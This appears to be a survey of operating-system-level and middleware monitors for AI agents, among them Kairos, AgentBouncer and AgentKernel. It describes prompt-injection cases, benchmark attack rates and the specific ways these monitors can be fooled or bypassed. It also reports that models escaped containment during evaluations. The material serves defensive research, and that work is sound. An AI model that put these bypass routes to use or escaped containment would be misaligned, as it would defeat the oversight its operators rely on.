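Kairos, published in October 2026, and AgentBouncer, published in November, both put a monitor at the operating system boundary and use a language model to recover some of the meaning missing at that level. AgentBouncer decides on each system call before it runs, while Kairos can postpone a decision until it has evidence of the action's effects.

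### Kairos: a sealed machine with three openings

Kairos runs the whole agent, including its tools, its memory and every process it starts, inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The monitor runs outside the microVM, on the host computer. Three channels connect the agent to the outside world: one to the user's project folder, one for network traffic, and a terminal for receiving the task and returning the answer.

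The monitor receives the same kinds of file operations and web requests whether the agent makes a tool call or runs a script it has just written. Kairos therefore works with unmodified agents, including closed-source ones. A proxy decrypts network traffic so that the monitor can read it. Kairos lets traffic to the company that runs the model through without a verdict, because the agent can't work without it and the design assumes the company does not help the attacker.

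If the virtual machine, the host and the monitor all work correctly, every outside effect passes through the monitor, and none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. This holds even if the agent behaves in a fully hostile way, whether because of a prompt injection, a misaligned model or a mistake. The guarantee does not cover harm from the text of the agent's answer.

The monitor first checks a written policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. It refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action immediately if the values that determine what the action does, such as the recipient or the command, came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. For example, it immediately releases a request that sends public data to a web address the user named.

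If the agent found that address in an email, the policy alone isn't enough to approve the request, so the monitor defers it to a "decision oracle", which can be a person, another rule engine or a language model. The oracle can approve only deferred requests and can't overturn a refusal. If the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the request.

### Holding an action until its consequences show

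Kairos treats a deferred action in one of three ways:

- It stages a file change, applying it to a copy of the folder that only the agent can see. The real folder stays as it was.
- It stalls a request whose answer the agent doesn't need, such as one that only reports success. The agent continues with a stand-in result.
- It blocks a request whose answer the agent does need, such as fetching a web page, and makes the agent wait for the oracle.

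The prototype distinguishes the two kinds of request by their HTTP method, on the assumption that an agent needs the response when it fetches something but not when it changes something. This is only a rough guide, since a request that creates a calendar entry may return a number the agent needs later.

In the main example from *Kairos*, Alice's agent sets up a code project by following a guide that Eve controls. One step is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use these hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work, but allowing them all would let the agent install Eve's script.

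Kairos stages the hook and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out Alice's private key. The policy forbids this, so the monitor refuses the request. The attempt is evidence that did not exist when the agent wrote the file, so the oracle discards the hook before it reaches Alice's real folder.

This evidence appears only if the hook acts before the task ends, because Kairos must then decide what to do with everything it is holding. A hook written to wait a week would have done nothing suspicious by then. If the oracle released the hook, it could later run on Alice's own computer with all of her permissions.

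Kairos can discard the file, but the model's input still records a successful installation because Kairos cannot access the agent's internals. After a refusal, the monitor therefore sends the agent a notice that lists the withheld actions, confirms that the rest of the task still stands and tells it to proceed. The agent may retry a withheld action only if the task explicitly requires it. Kairos enforces the refusal, but the notice is advisory, so an agent that overlooks it might still tell Alice that the hook is in place.

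Kairos can withhold a step and carry it out later, while the monitors in Schneider's proof can only let a program continue or halt it. The prototype keeps only one batch of held actions at a time, so the oracle must settle that batch before another action can be held.

### What the tests of Kairos measured

The main test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. Progent, one of the competing defences, limits tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the user's task.

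| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks solved | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, with policies | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Kairos let through slightly more attacks than CaMeL but solved more than twice as many ordinary tasks. Its small advantage over the undefended agent is probably noise, since the team ran each configuration only once. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83 per cent of actions without consulting the oracle, which kept extra token use to 17.7 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent under attack.

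AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, suits Kairos's approach because nobody can list the right steps in advance. With GPT-4o as the agent, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks solved fell only from 53.3 to 51.7 per cent. But under attack, the share of tasks solved fell from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent, because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62 per cent.

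This overhead could grow in long sessions because the oracle does not mark an action's values as trusted when it releases the action. The next action that uses one of those values must also go to the oracle.

A third benchmark, AutoDojo, used an attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacker succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases against the defended agent and 52.4 per cent against an undefended one. The successes against the defence came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, and the oracle treated those instructions as the user's own. The attacker knew only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew how the oracle works could probably do better.

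None of these security tests ran at the operating system boundary, which Kairos is designed to guard. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, with no real files or connections, so an adapter replaced the boundary and turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. These events included the tool's name and arguments, which a monitor at the real boundary would not receive. The results are good evidence for postponing decisions, but they don't show how well the policy and the oracle would judge file operations and web requests without that information, which is the hard part of the semantic gap.

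The team measured speed on the real mechanism, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

Kairos also recognises trusted and sensitive values by comparing text, ignoring only differences in capitalisation and spacing. An agent that encoded Alice's key before sending it would defeat the comparison. The monitor would still defer a request to an unknown address, but it could release one to an address the policy trusts. When judging whether the right actions get through, the paper therefore assumes that a hijacked agent does not disguise data. FORGE does not need this assumption, but it has to follow data inside the agent's software.

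### AgentBouncer: a verdict before each system call

AgentBouncer uses a standard Linux feature that lets the kernel pass selected system calls to another program before carrying them out. Joos and Pradel apply it to calls that touch files, run or stop programs, or use the network. Web traffic also goes through a decrypting proxy, which gives the monitor the full address and contents of each request.

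Even a command that lists a folder makes many system calls. An ordinary coding task required 28,167 decisions on average, and Joos and Pradel estimate that having a model make all of them would take 25.5 hours and cost about 13 dollars per task. AgentBouncer therefore tries three quicker methods before it calls the model:

1. It reuses the verdict if the model has already judged the same request during this task.
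2. It applies a fixed profile of 60 rules that allow common requests, such as running the system's own programs. An operator can add prohibitions.
3. It allows the request if the model has already approved the same kind of access to everything in that folder.

The profile handled 96.69 per cent of decisions, and the stored verdicts handled another 3.28 per cent. The model handled the rest, an average of 7.8 decisions per task.

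For each of these, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should deny an unsafe request no matter how necessary it seems, and the less necessary a request appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

The same request can therefore get different verdicts. The file `~/.bashrc` holds commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Adding a line to it is reasonable if the user asked the agent to change the terminal's settings, but suspicious if the user asked it to update a project's documentation.

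A denied system call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the program keeps running. With `validate_patch`, the deletion failed, but the tool still checked the code change and the agent finished its task. AgentBouncer also adds a summary of the model's denials to the tool's result, which can alert the agent that something is wrong.

### Three hundred and forty attacks on real files

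Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check an agent's repairs. They delivered each goal in four ways: as an instruction in the task, inside a malicious tool, in a script already on the machine, and in project code that runs during testing. The attacks ran in isolated containers with decoy files, so the monitor had to handle real system calls. Both the agent and AgentBouncer's judge used GPT-5.6 Luna.

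| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard | Tool calls, with a classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
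| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% |

Drift, which checks tool calls, stopped about two thirds of the attacks written into the task but none of the 255 hidden in a tool, a script or the project. Llama Guard achieved its low attack rate by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSpec stopped many hidden attacks only because one of its rules blocked every use of Python, which coding agents need constantly.

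AgentSentinel shows why timing matters. It watches events on the machine and kills the process that causes a harmful one, but in 24 attacks the full damage had already happened by then.

AgentBouncer had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent solved. It denied something in 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of harmless calls failed as a result. Many of the mistaken denials during attack runs were for reads of `/etc/passwd`, which the folder-listing command uses to look up users' names. When the command can't read the file, it prints numeric user IDs instead.

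The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost 38 per cent more, an increase of about a third of a cent. The delay would annoy a programmer waiting for each answer but matters little for an agent that works unattended. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much delay because it called a model about 64 times per task.

### Where the model's judgement fails

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without its model, so it denied every request the profile didn't allow. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of the tasks, and even in those tasks it never changed the project's source code. With the model, 36 attacks succeeded, so each depended on a request that the model had approved, either directly or through a stored verdict.

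Kairos's oracle had a similar role. In a test on AgentDojo that made Kairos refuse every deferred action, the share of ordinary tasks solved fell from 85.1 to 42.7 per cent, with no measurable change in successful attacks. In both systems, the fixed rules supply most of the security and the model makes the agent usable, though AgentBouncer's model also weakens security somewhat.

Most of AgentBouncer's 36 failures were steps that looked harmless alone, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others came from missing information. AgentBouncer gives the model the name of the file a program is trying to write to but not the content, so 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious commands in `~/.bashrc` succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the content, which should help in this case but would also give an attacker more text to mislead it with.

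AgentBouncer withholds tool results from the judge model, but an injection can still affect the task description, the tool call and the agent's stated reason, which the judge does see. Attacks that used the task description succeeded in 14.12 per cent of cases, twice the rate of the others. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test gives little evidence of how AgentBouncer would perform against an attacker who adapts to the judge. Kairos was tested against an adaptive attacker, but on a simulated boundary, whereas AgentBouncer's test involved real effects.

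Storing verdicts can extend one mistake to later requests. In one run, the model allowed a harmless search to read a file under `/sys`, where Linux exposes system settings, and extended its approval to the whole folder. A malicious tool later read another setting there without the model judging the request. That setting was hardly secret, and stored verdicts caused only 2 of the 36 failures, but approving a whole folder in this way could expose more valuable contents.

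### Checking a request and limiting a program's reach

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes request mediation, which inspects a request and admits or rejects it, from a resource boundary, which limits what any admitted program can reach. In its study of coding agents, getting past a request check removed the need for someone else's approval only where no resource boundary still applied.

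An organisation therefore needs to know what remains protected after a wrong approval. In Kairos, the virtual machine limits which resources a program can reach, so even if the oracle approves something harmful, the program has no direct access to the rest of the user's disk. AgentBouncer mainly checks requests, but it keeps checking a program's system calls after letting it start, so one mistaken approval doesn't give the program unrestricted access.

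A resource boundary can't control how an agent uses the resources it is allowed to reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Google's mortgage example has the same gap.

### The objection that capable models will escape

Both systems depend on the agent being unable to break through the boundary. Kairos's guarantees do not cover an escape from the virtual machine, and AgentBouncer relies on the Linux kernel being secure. Critics argue that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026) predicts in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that such containment "won't work". The post quotes a tester who concluded from the successes of GPT-5.6-Cyber that an ordinary virtual machine has too many features that can be attacked, even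 one as innocuous as a display.

A microVM omits many of these features, but Kairos adds a file-sharing service and a decrypting proxy. Both run on the host and process whatever the agent sends them, so a flaw in either might let the agent escape the microVM.

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models compromised some of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal evaluations in July 2026. The company says this happened after a shared service inside the boundary gave the agents a route that no monitor fully controlled.

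*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident exposed an incomplete boundary and does not prove that containment must fail. It argues that designers have to apply complete mediation, least privilege and information flow control to everything the agent can reach, including shared services and indirect routes. It adds that people can analyse explicit rules and their enforcement mechanisms, but can test a model only against the attacks they think of.

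The reply rebuts the claim that containment is impossible. A reference monitor must not leave any route uncontrolled, and designers can close such a route once they know about it. But the same reply would fit almost any escape, because people can always say afterwards that the designers missed a route. It doesn't show that anyone can build a sound boundary around real systems before a capable agent finds a gap. The paper concedes that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A full operating system kernel cannot come close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism, and more capable models make each remaining flaw more dangerous.

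To be useful, agents also need to communicate across the boundary. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that personal agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through email, chat and shared documents. Even a perfect virtual machine would carry those messages as intended, so protection would depend on how well the monitor assessed their contents.

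Designers can still limit the damage from an escape. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and reports that better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while wider access has increased the possible damage. Willison's own sandboxes limit the damage by having a proxy hold the keys and add them to approved requests on their way out. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the sandbox, an agent that escapes may still reach the keys, so there is good reason to run the proxy on a different computer.

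## AgentKernel: one layer around models, tools, memory and other agents

*AgentKernel*, a September 2026 design from Tsinghua University, adds a mandatory layer above the operating system to settle questions the operating system cannot, such as whether the text in a file came from a reliable memory or a poisoned one, and whether one agent has the right to give another agent work. The layer covers models, tools, memory and other agents together, so it takes in more of an agent's interactions than CaMeL, FORGE or Kairos.

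### Three connections and four services

The agent's program connects to everything outside it through three narrow adapters, one each for models, tools and stored data. The policy sits behind the adapters, so a company can change its agent software without rewriting its rules.

Four services work along these paths:

- Identity establishes which agent is acting, who built it, who runs it and the most it may ever do.
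- Perception labels and filters text before it reaches the model.
- Cognition controls what enters long-term memory and which agents may retrieve it.
- Execution checks each tool call and limits what the tool's processes can do on the machine.

A local component, the Agent Kernel, keeps the agent's signing key and hosts the services. A remote Global Agent Registry enrols developers and issues signed credentials for each agent, which it can also revoke.

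### A hidden instruction in a code review comment

In the paper's main example, a coordinating agent asks one software agent to review a proposed code change and another to deploy it if the review is favourable. An attacker adds a comment with a hidden instruction to the change. In an unprotected system, the reviewing agent follows the instruction and stores a summary that recommends the malicious code. The deploying agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as fact and releases the code.

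AgentKernel's identity service lets the reviewer verify that its task came from the coordinator, which stops an outsider from posing as the coordinator. But the attacker here doesn't need to pose as anyone, because the reviewer reads comments as part of its job.

The comment then goes through the perception service. A tagger records its origin, the time and one of five trust levels. A filter searches for known attack phrases and disguised text, and a small language model checks whether the comment is an attempt to manipulate the agent. A final detector looks for attacks spread over several conversation turns. If the comment merely tells reviewers that the failing security test is a known false alarm, it may well pass all these checks, because it contains no attack phrase and could be true.

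When the reviewer's summary goes into memory, the cognition service labels each statement separately. Each label has one part for trust and one for secrecy, as in FIDES. The paper's example is a session containing a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session would have to be untrusted and secret, which would make most of the memory unusable. Separate labels keep the preference trusted and public. In the review, a statement from the team's own test log could stay trusted, while the claim about a false alarm would carry the comment's untrusted label.

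AgentKernel marks retrieved memories as data. Its designers write that the model then cannot interpret them as instructions, but a mark in the model's input is only advisory, as David C's post for the NCSC explains. AgentKernel makes its binding check when the deployer asks to release the code. It first applies fixed rules to the tool call, and it sends unclear or high-impact calls to a second language model, which may bring in a person. It then restricts the tool's system calls to a list computed for that tool call. Afterwards, it compares the agent's account of its work with the recorded actions.

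The label on the stored false claim matters most in this case. Releasing code is the deployer's job, so the deployer's identity and its list of system calls both permit the release. A rule can hold the release if the claim is still labelled untrusted, but if that label has been lost, the later checks will probably allow it.

AgentKernel makes that loss more likely by giving text from agents with verified identities a higher starting trust level. The reviewer's identity is genuine, so its summary starts at that higher level even though it repeats an attacker's claim. Multi-CaMeL guards against this mistake by separating instructions from data.

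### Working out where a statement came from

Labelling statements separately requires knowing which sources each one depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as an open problem for language models, so FORGE links a reply to everything the model read.

*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, is just as cautious. It combines the labels of everything a command reads and keeps one label per file, which persists after the command ends. If a command copies one untrusted comment into a long log, every later command that reads the log inherits the untrusted label. Flowsh allows this label creep to avoid missing an influence.

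AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments by source and finds the segments that support each statement. It then looks for the lowest label that still supports the statement, allowing a small loss of content. When two labels both work and neither is lower than the other, such as "trusted and secret" and "untrusted and public", the system keeps both.

However, the text that supports a sentence may not be the text that led the model to write it. The attacker's comment might lead the model to write "safe to deploy", and the search might then find enough support for that sentence in the test log. AgentKernel's designers concede that an attacker can blur the boundaries between segments to get a label that is too lenient. They accept this risk to keep the memory usable, and rely on the execution service to limit the damage. That service would still allow a release within the deployer's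 permissions.

### Permissions as an intersection

AgentKernel combines the limits set by the developer, the operator and the current context with one rule:

S(effective) = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

Each S is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that are in every set. Suppose the deploying agent's developer allows four actions. The operator allows three of those and, by mistake, password reading. While the untrusted summary is in the model's input, the context allows only two actions.

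| Action | Developer | Operator | Context | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release code | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete branches | Yes | No | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Read passwords | No | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |

A union would allow any action that at least one party permits, so the operator's mistake would expose the passwords. Under the intersection, any party can block an action, so the mistake has no effect.

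The rule corrects a mistake only where someone else has set a tighter limit. If the operator had forgotten to withhold branch deletion and the context didn't restrict it either, the agent could delete branches. AgentKernel says that its guarantees survive a careless operator, but this is true only in the sense that the agent can never exceed the limit the developer signed.

The paper also applies the intersection to skills, the packaged abilities that an agent combines into a workflow. Taken literally, this would make many workflows useless. A skill that only reads files and a skill that only sends messages have no permission in common, so a workflow that needs both could do nothing. An intersection makes sense when several authorities rule on the same action, but tools with different jobs need different permissions. The paper also describes a more workable check, which compares each call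 with the agent's own limit and the permissions declared for that tool.

### Who holds the key, and what a child agent may do

Each agent has an identity card signed by the registry. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that work together, defines such a card as a signature over the agent's identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. AgentKernel's card also ties the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in.

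The Agent Kernel keeps the private key that matches the card. The agent can request a signature but never holds the key, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key and keep impersonating the agent from another machine. The attacker can act only through the hijacked agent and within its permissions. The kernel will still sign for a hijacked agent, though, so a signature proves which agent acted but not whether it was acting on the user's wishes.

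An agent also needs the kernel's help to create another agent. The kernel checks that the child asks for nothing its parent lacks, enforces a maximum depth and makes the child's card expire no later than the parent's. The coordinator might have four permissions: reading code, commenting, running tests and releasing. It gives the reviewer the first two, and the reviewer gives a helper only the first:

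S(helper) ⊆ S(reviewer) ⊆ S(coordinator)

⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second. A hijacked reviewer therefore cannot create a helper that releases code, but it can still write a misleading summary for the deployer, which received its release permission from the coordinator. Delegation narrows an agent's own permissions but doesn't limit its influence on agents with other permissions.

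Revoking the reviewer's card also invalidates the helper's, and revoking the coordinator's card invalidates all the others. The AgentKernel paper says this happens atomically, meaning everywhere at once or not at all. *NostrAgent* (2026), another delegation design, uses a more modest mechanism. Each delegation record points to its parent, and a program that checks a permission follows the chain upwards and rejects the permission if it finds a revoked ancestor. Descendants therefore keep their authority until the next check after a revocation.

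AgentKernel has a remote registry and many local kernels, and the paper does not explain how a revocation would reach every kernel at the same moment. A kernel that has not received the revocation could keep accepting the old card, like the four out-of-date gateways in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Revoking the reviewer also leaves its summary in memory. The summary's recorded history leads back to the reviewer's card, so an operator could find and delete the summary.

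### No second route

All of this depends on a condition that the paper states plainly. The agent must have no parallel access to the same models, tools or stores. One leftover route is enough to defeat a service:

- A deployer with an old cloud password in its settings can release code without the tool adapter.
- A reviewer that can write to a shared folder can leave its summary there, and the deployer will read it without a label.
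- An agent with its own key for a model provider can send the attacker's comment to a model that no filter protects.

The AgentKernel paper leaves closing these routes to whoever installs the system, and suggests automated checks for stray files and connections as future work. He and Yu's broker likewise leaves its operators the hard task of finding every stray password.

The designers also say that it hardly matters whether AgentKernel runs as a gateway, as a sidecar or as a library inside the agent's program. This seems inconsistent with their criticism of Microsoft's toolkit for sharing a process with the agent. Hostile code in that process could also tamper with an AgentKernel library or read the passwords it holds. AgentKernel therefore has to run in a separate process for its controls to hold.

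### What the paper argues and what it measures

*AgentKernel* reports no attack tests, timings or results from a working system. Its designers call it a positioning paper and say a full evaluation is pending. They argue for the security properties in prose and leave formal proofs to later publications. They also give AgentKernel full marks in a comparison with six existing systems, but people can already run those systems.

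If the kernel checks every new card against its parent's, permissions cannot grow along a chain, whatever the agents do. This part of the argument is sound without experiments, but other claims need measurement. Nobody has shown how accurately the memory service labels text written to confuse it, how well its search works with millions of stored items, or how much delay the system-call limits add when many agents run at once.

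The claim that the four services back one another up is also weaker than it looks. According to the design principles, a failure in one service does not spread to the others. But according to the later security analysis, a wrong identity leads to a wrong trust level, which leads to a wrong label and then to an overly permissive list of system calls. Each service checks what it receives from the one before, so an error has to get past several checks, but these have not been tested against deliberate deception.

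AgentKernel also argues that strong security makes agents more capable, because operators will grant wider access once they trust the boundary. This is plausible for a company that would otherwise ban agents. But in tests of systems such as CaMeL, strict policies stopped agents from completing many ordinary tasks. AgentKernel's memory labels and context limits would have to block fewer of these tasks, and there is no evidence yet on whether they do.

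### A trusted computing base with language models in it

Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely. AgentKernel's trusted computing base includes the registry, the Agent Kernel, the three adapters, the part of Linux that enforces the system-call limits, and the cryptography. The security analysis also assumes the rest of the host's kernel has not been compromised. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

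The paper's formal list of trusted parts omits two language models, one that filters incoming text and one that judges unclear actions. Its discussion of limitations correctly includes both in the trusted computing base, because their mistakes affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. Because the base contains neural networks, AgentKernel as a whole does not meet Anderson's requirement. The designers admit that the base is large and that they have not tried to minimise it. Having only three adapters reduces the number of places where an agent can attack the layer, but not the amount of software that has to work correctly.

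Every piece of text has to pass through the filters, but they can still let harmful text through. AgentKernel's designers expect the filters to fail independently because each checks different features. If three filters each missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But an attacker who adapts will look for wording that fools every filter, and if the wording that fooled one also fooled the others, up to one attack in ten could get through.

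A smaller core might still be verifiable. Checking signatures, comparing sets of permissions and applying a fixed list are short, predictable tasks, and David and colleagues have proved a similar monitor correct in Lean. The language models could stay outside that core if they could only add refusals, because a model's mistake might then let a harmful text through but could never allow an action that the fixed rules forbid.

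AgentKernel's action judge has more power than that. It decides the cases that the fixed rules cannot settle, and the actions it approves go ahead. The designers ask whether they could remove the judge. Doing so might make AgentKernel much less useful, since AgentBouncer's agent solved few tasks without approvals from AgentBouncer's model.

### Observing every step, intervening in a few

An agent's earlier steps often determine whether a later one is safe. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore separates observing a step from intervening in it. A reasoning plane makes every decision, and four other planes carry the decisions out through the network, identity, computer and data systems that companies already have. By default, an action does not go ahead if any plane that must act first fails to do so.

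The reasoning plane is present at seven points. It observes the agent forming a plan, retrieving information, choosing a tool, filling in the details, carrying out the action and receiving the result, and it observes the system writing the record. At most of them it simply lets the agent continue. When it does intervene, it has six options:

- pause the agent
- refer the decision to a person or a higher authority
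- narrow the agent's permissions
- change the request
- wait until a condition holds
- roll back to an earlier state

Tallam argues that a monitor present only where refusals are expected would lack the history it needs. In the code review case, the reasoning plane would record that the deployer had retrieved an untrusted summary and let the deployer continue. When the deployer later asked to release the code, that record could be the reason for referring the decision to a person.

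Most agent software does not yet make this possible. Nearly all of it lets an outside program inspect a tool call just before it runs, but little of it exposes a plan while the agent is forming it, which Tallam considers the most valuable point. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be rolled back.

Like AgentKernel, the architecture limits an agent to the permissions held by everyone in its chain of delegation. Tallam programmed this core and tested it on 5,000 random chains. The core computed the correct permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator did not have. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, but Tallam estimates that real identity systems take tens of milliseconds. The agent and the four enforcing parts were simulated, so the tests do not show that the full architecture would stop an attack on a live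 agent.

One result also applies to other control layers. In 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted a random record from a log whose entries were linked by hashes. Checking the links detected only 88.2 per cent of the deletions, because no later entry refers to the last one, so deleting it leaves no gap. Tallam detected every deletion by also signing the latest hash regularly.

### Keeping control when the agent changes

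Organisations also switch between agents from different companies, and an approval given in the old agent may not mean the same thing in the new one. DeepSeek's agent software, for example, asks for approval of a single tool call, whereas OpenAI's Codex can extend an approval to a category of commands for a whole session. In *HGC*, Majid (2026) proposes a Host Governance Contract to keep such decisions with the organisation. The agent software proposes actions, and a host controlled by the organisation decides whether to allow them and records what happened.

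The host keeps five linked records: which agent software it accepted, whose authority the work relies on, the exact action proposed, the decision, and what is known about the result. Majid illustrates them with a purchase:

1. A manager approves an order that the first agent has prepared. The agent then changes the delivery address, so the host requires a new approval.
2. The host uses up its single right to send the approved order and sends it. The connection fails before an answer arrives, so the host records the outcome as unknown.
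3. The organisation switches to a second agent. The host blocks the first agent from sending anything more and passes the unresolved order on to the second.
4. The second agent proposes the same purchase under a new number. The host holds the proposal, because the first order may have gone through.
5. The host checks the purchasing system, finds the first order and cancels the duplicate.

Without the host's record, the second agent might have interpreted the missing answer as a failure and ordered the goods again. Under the contract, sending confidential documents to a new model provider also counts as a disclosure and needs its own decision. Kairos, by contrast, lets traffic to the model's provider through without a verdict.

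Majid offers short arguments for three safety properties and proposes 13 tests, but reports no implementation. The arguments assume that every governed action passes through the host and that the host's records survive a crash.

This caution means that, by default, one unknown outcome blocks every other governed action in the same piece of work. If the host uses up its right to send and then crashes before sending, it cannot use that right again. The guarantee covers only what the host sends, so a supplier's faulty system could still process one order twice. Majid leaves open how several hosts would coordinate their holds when one agent delegates work to another.
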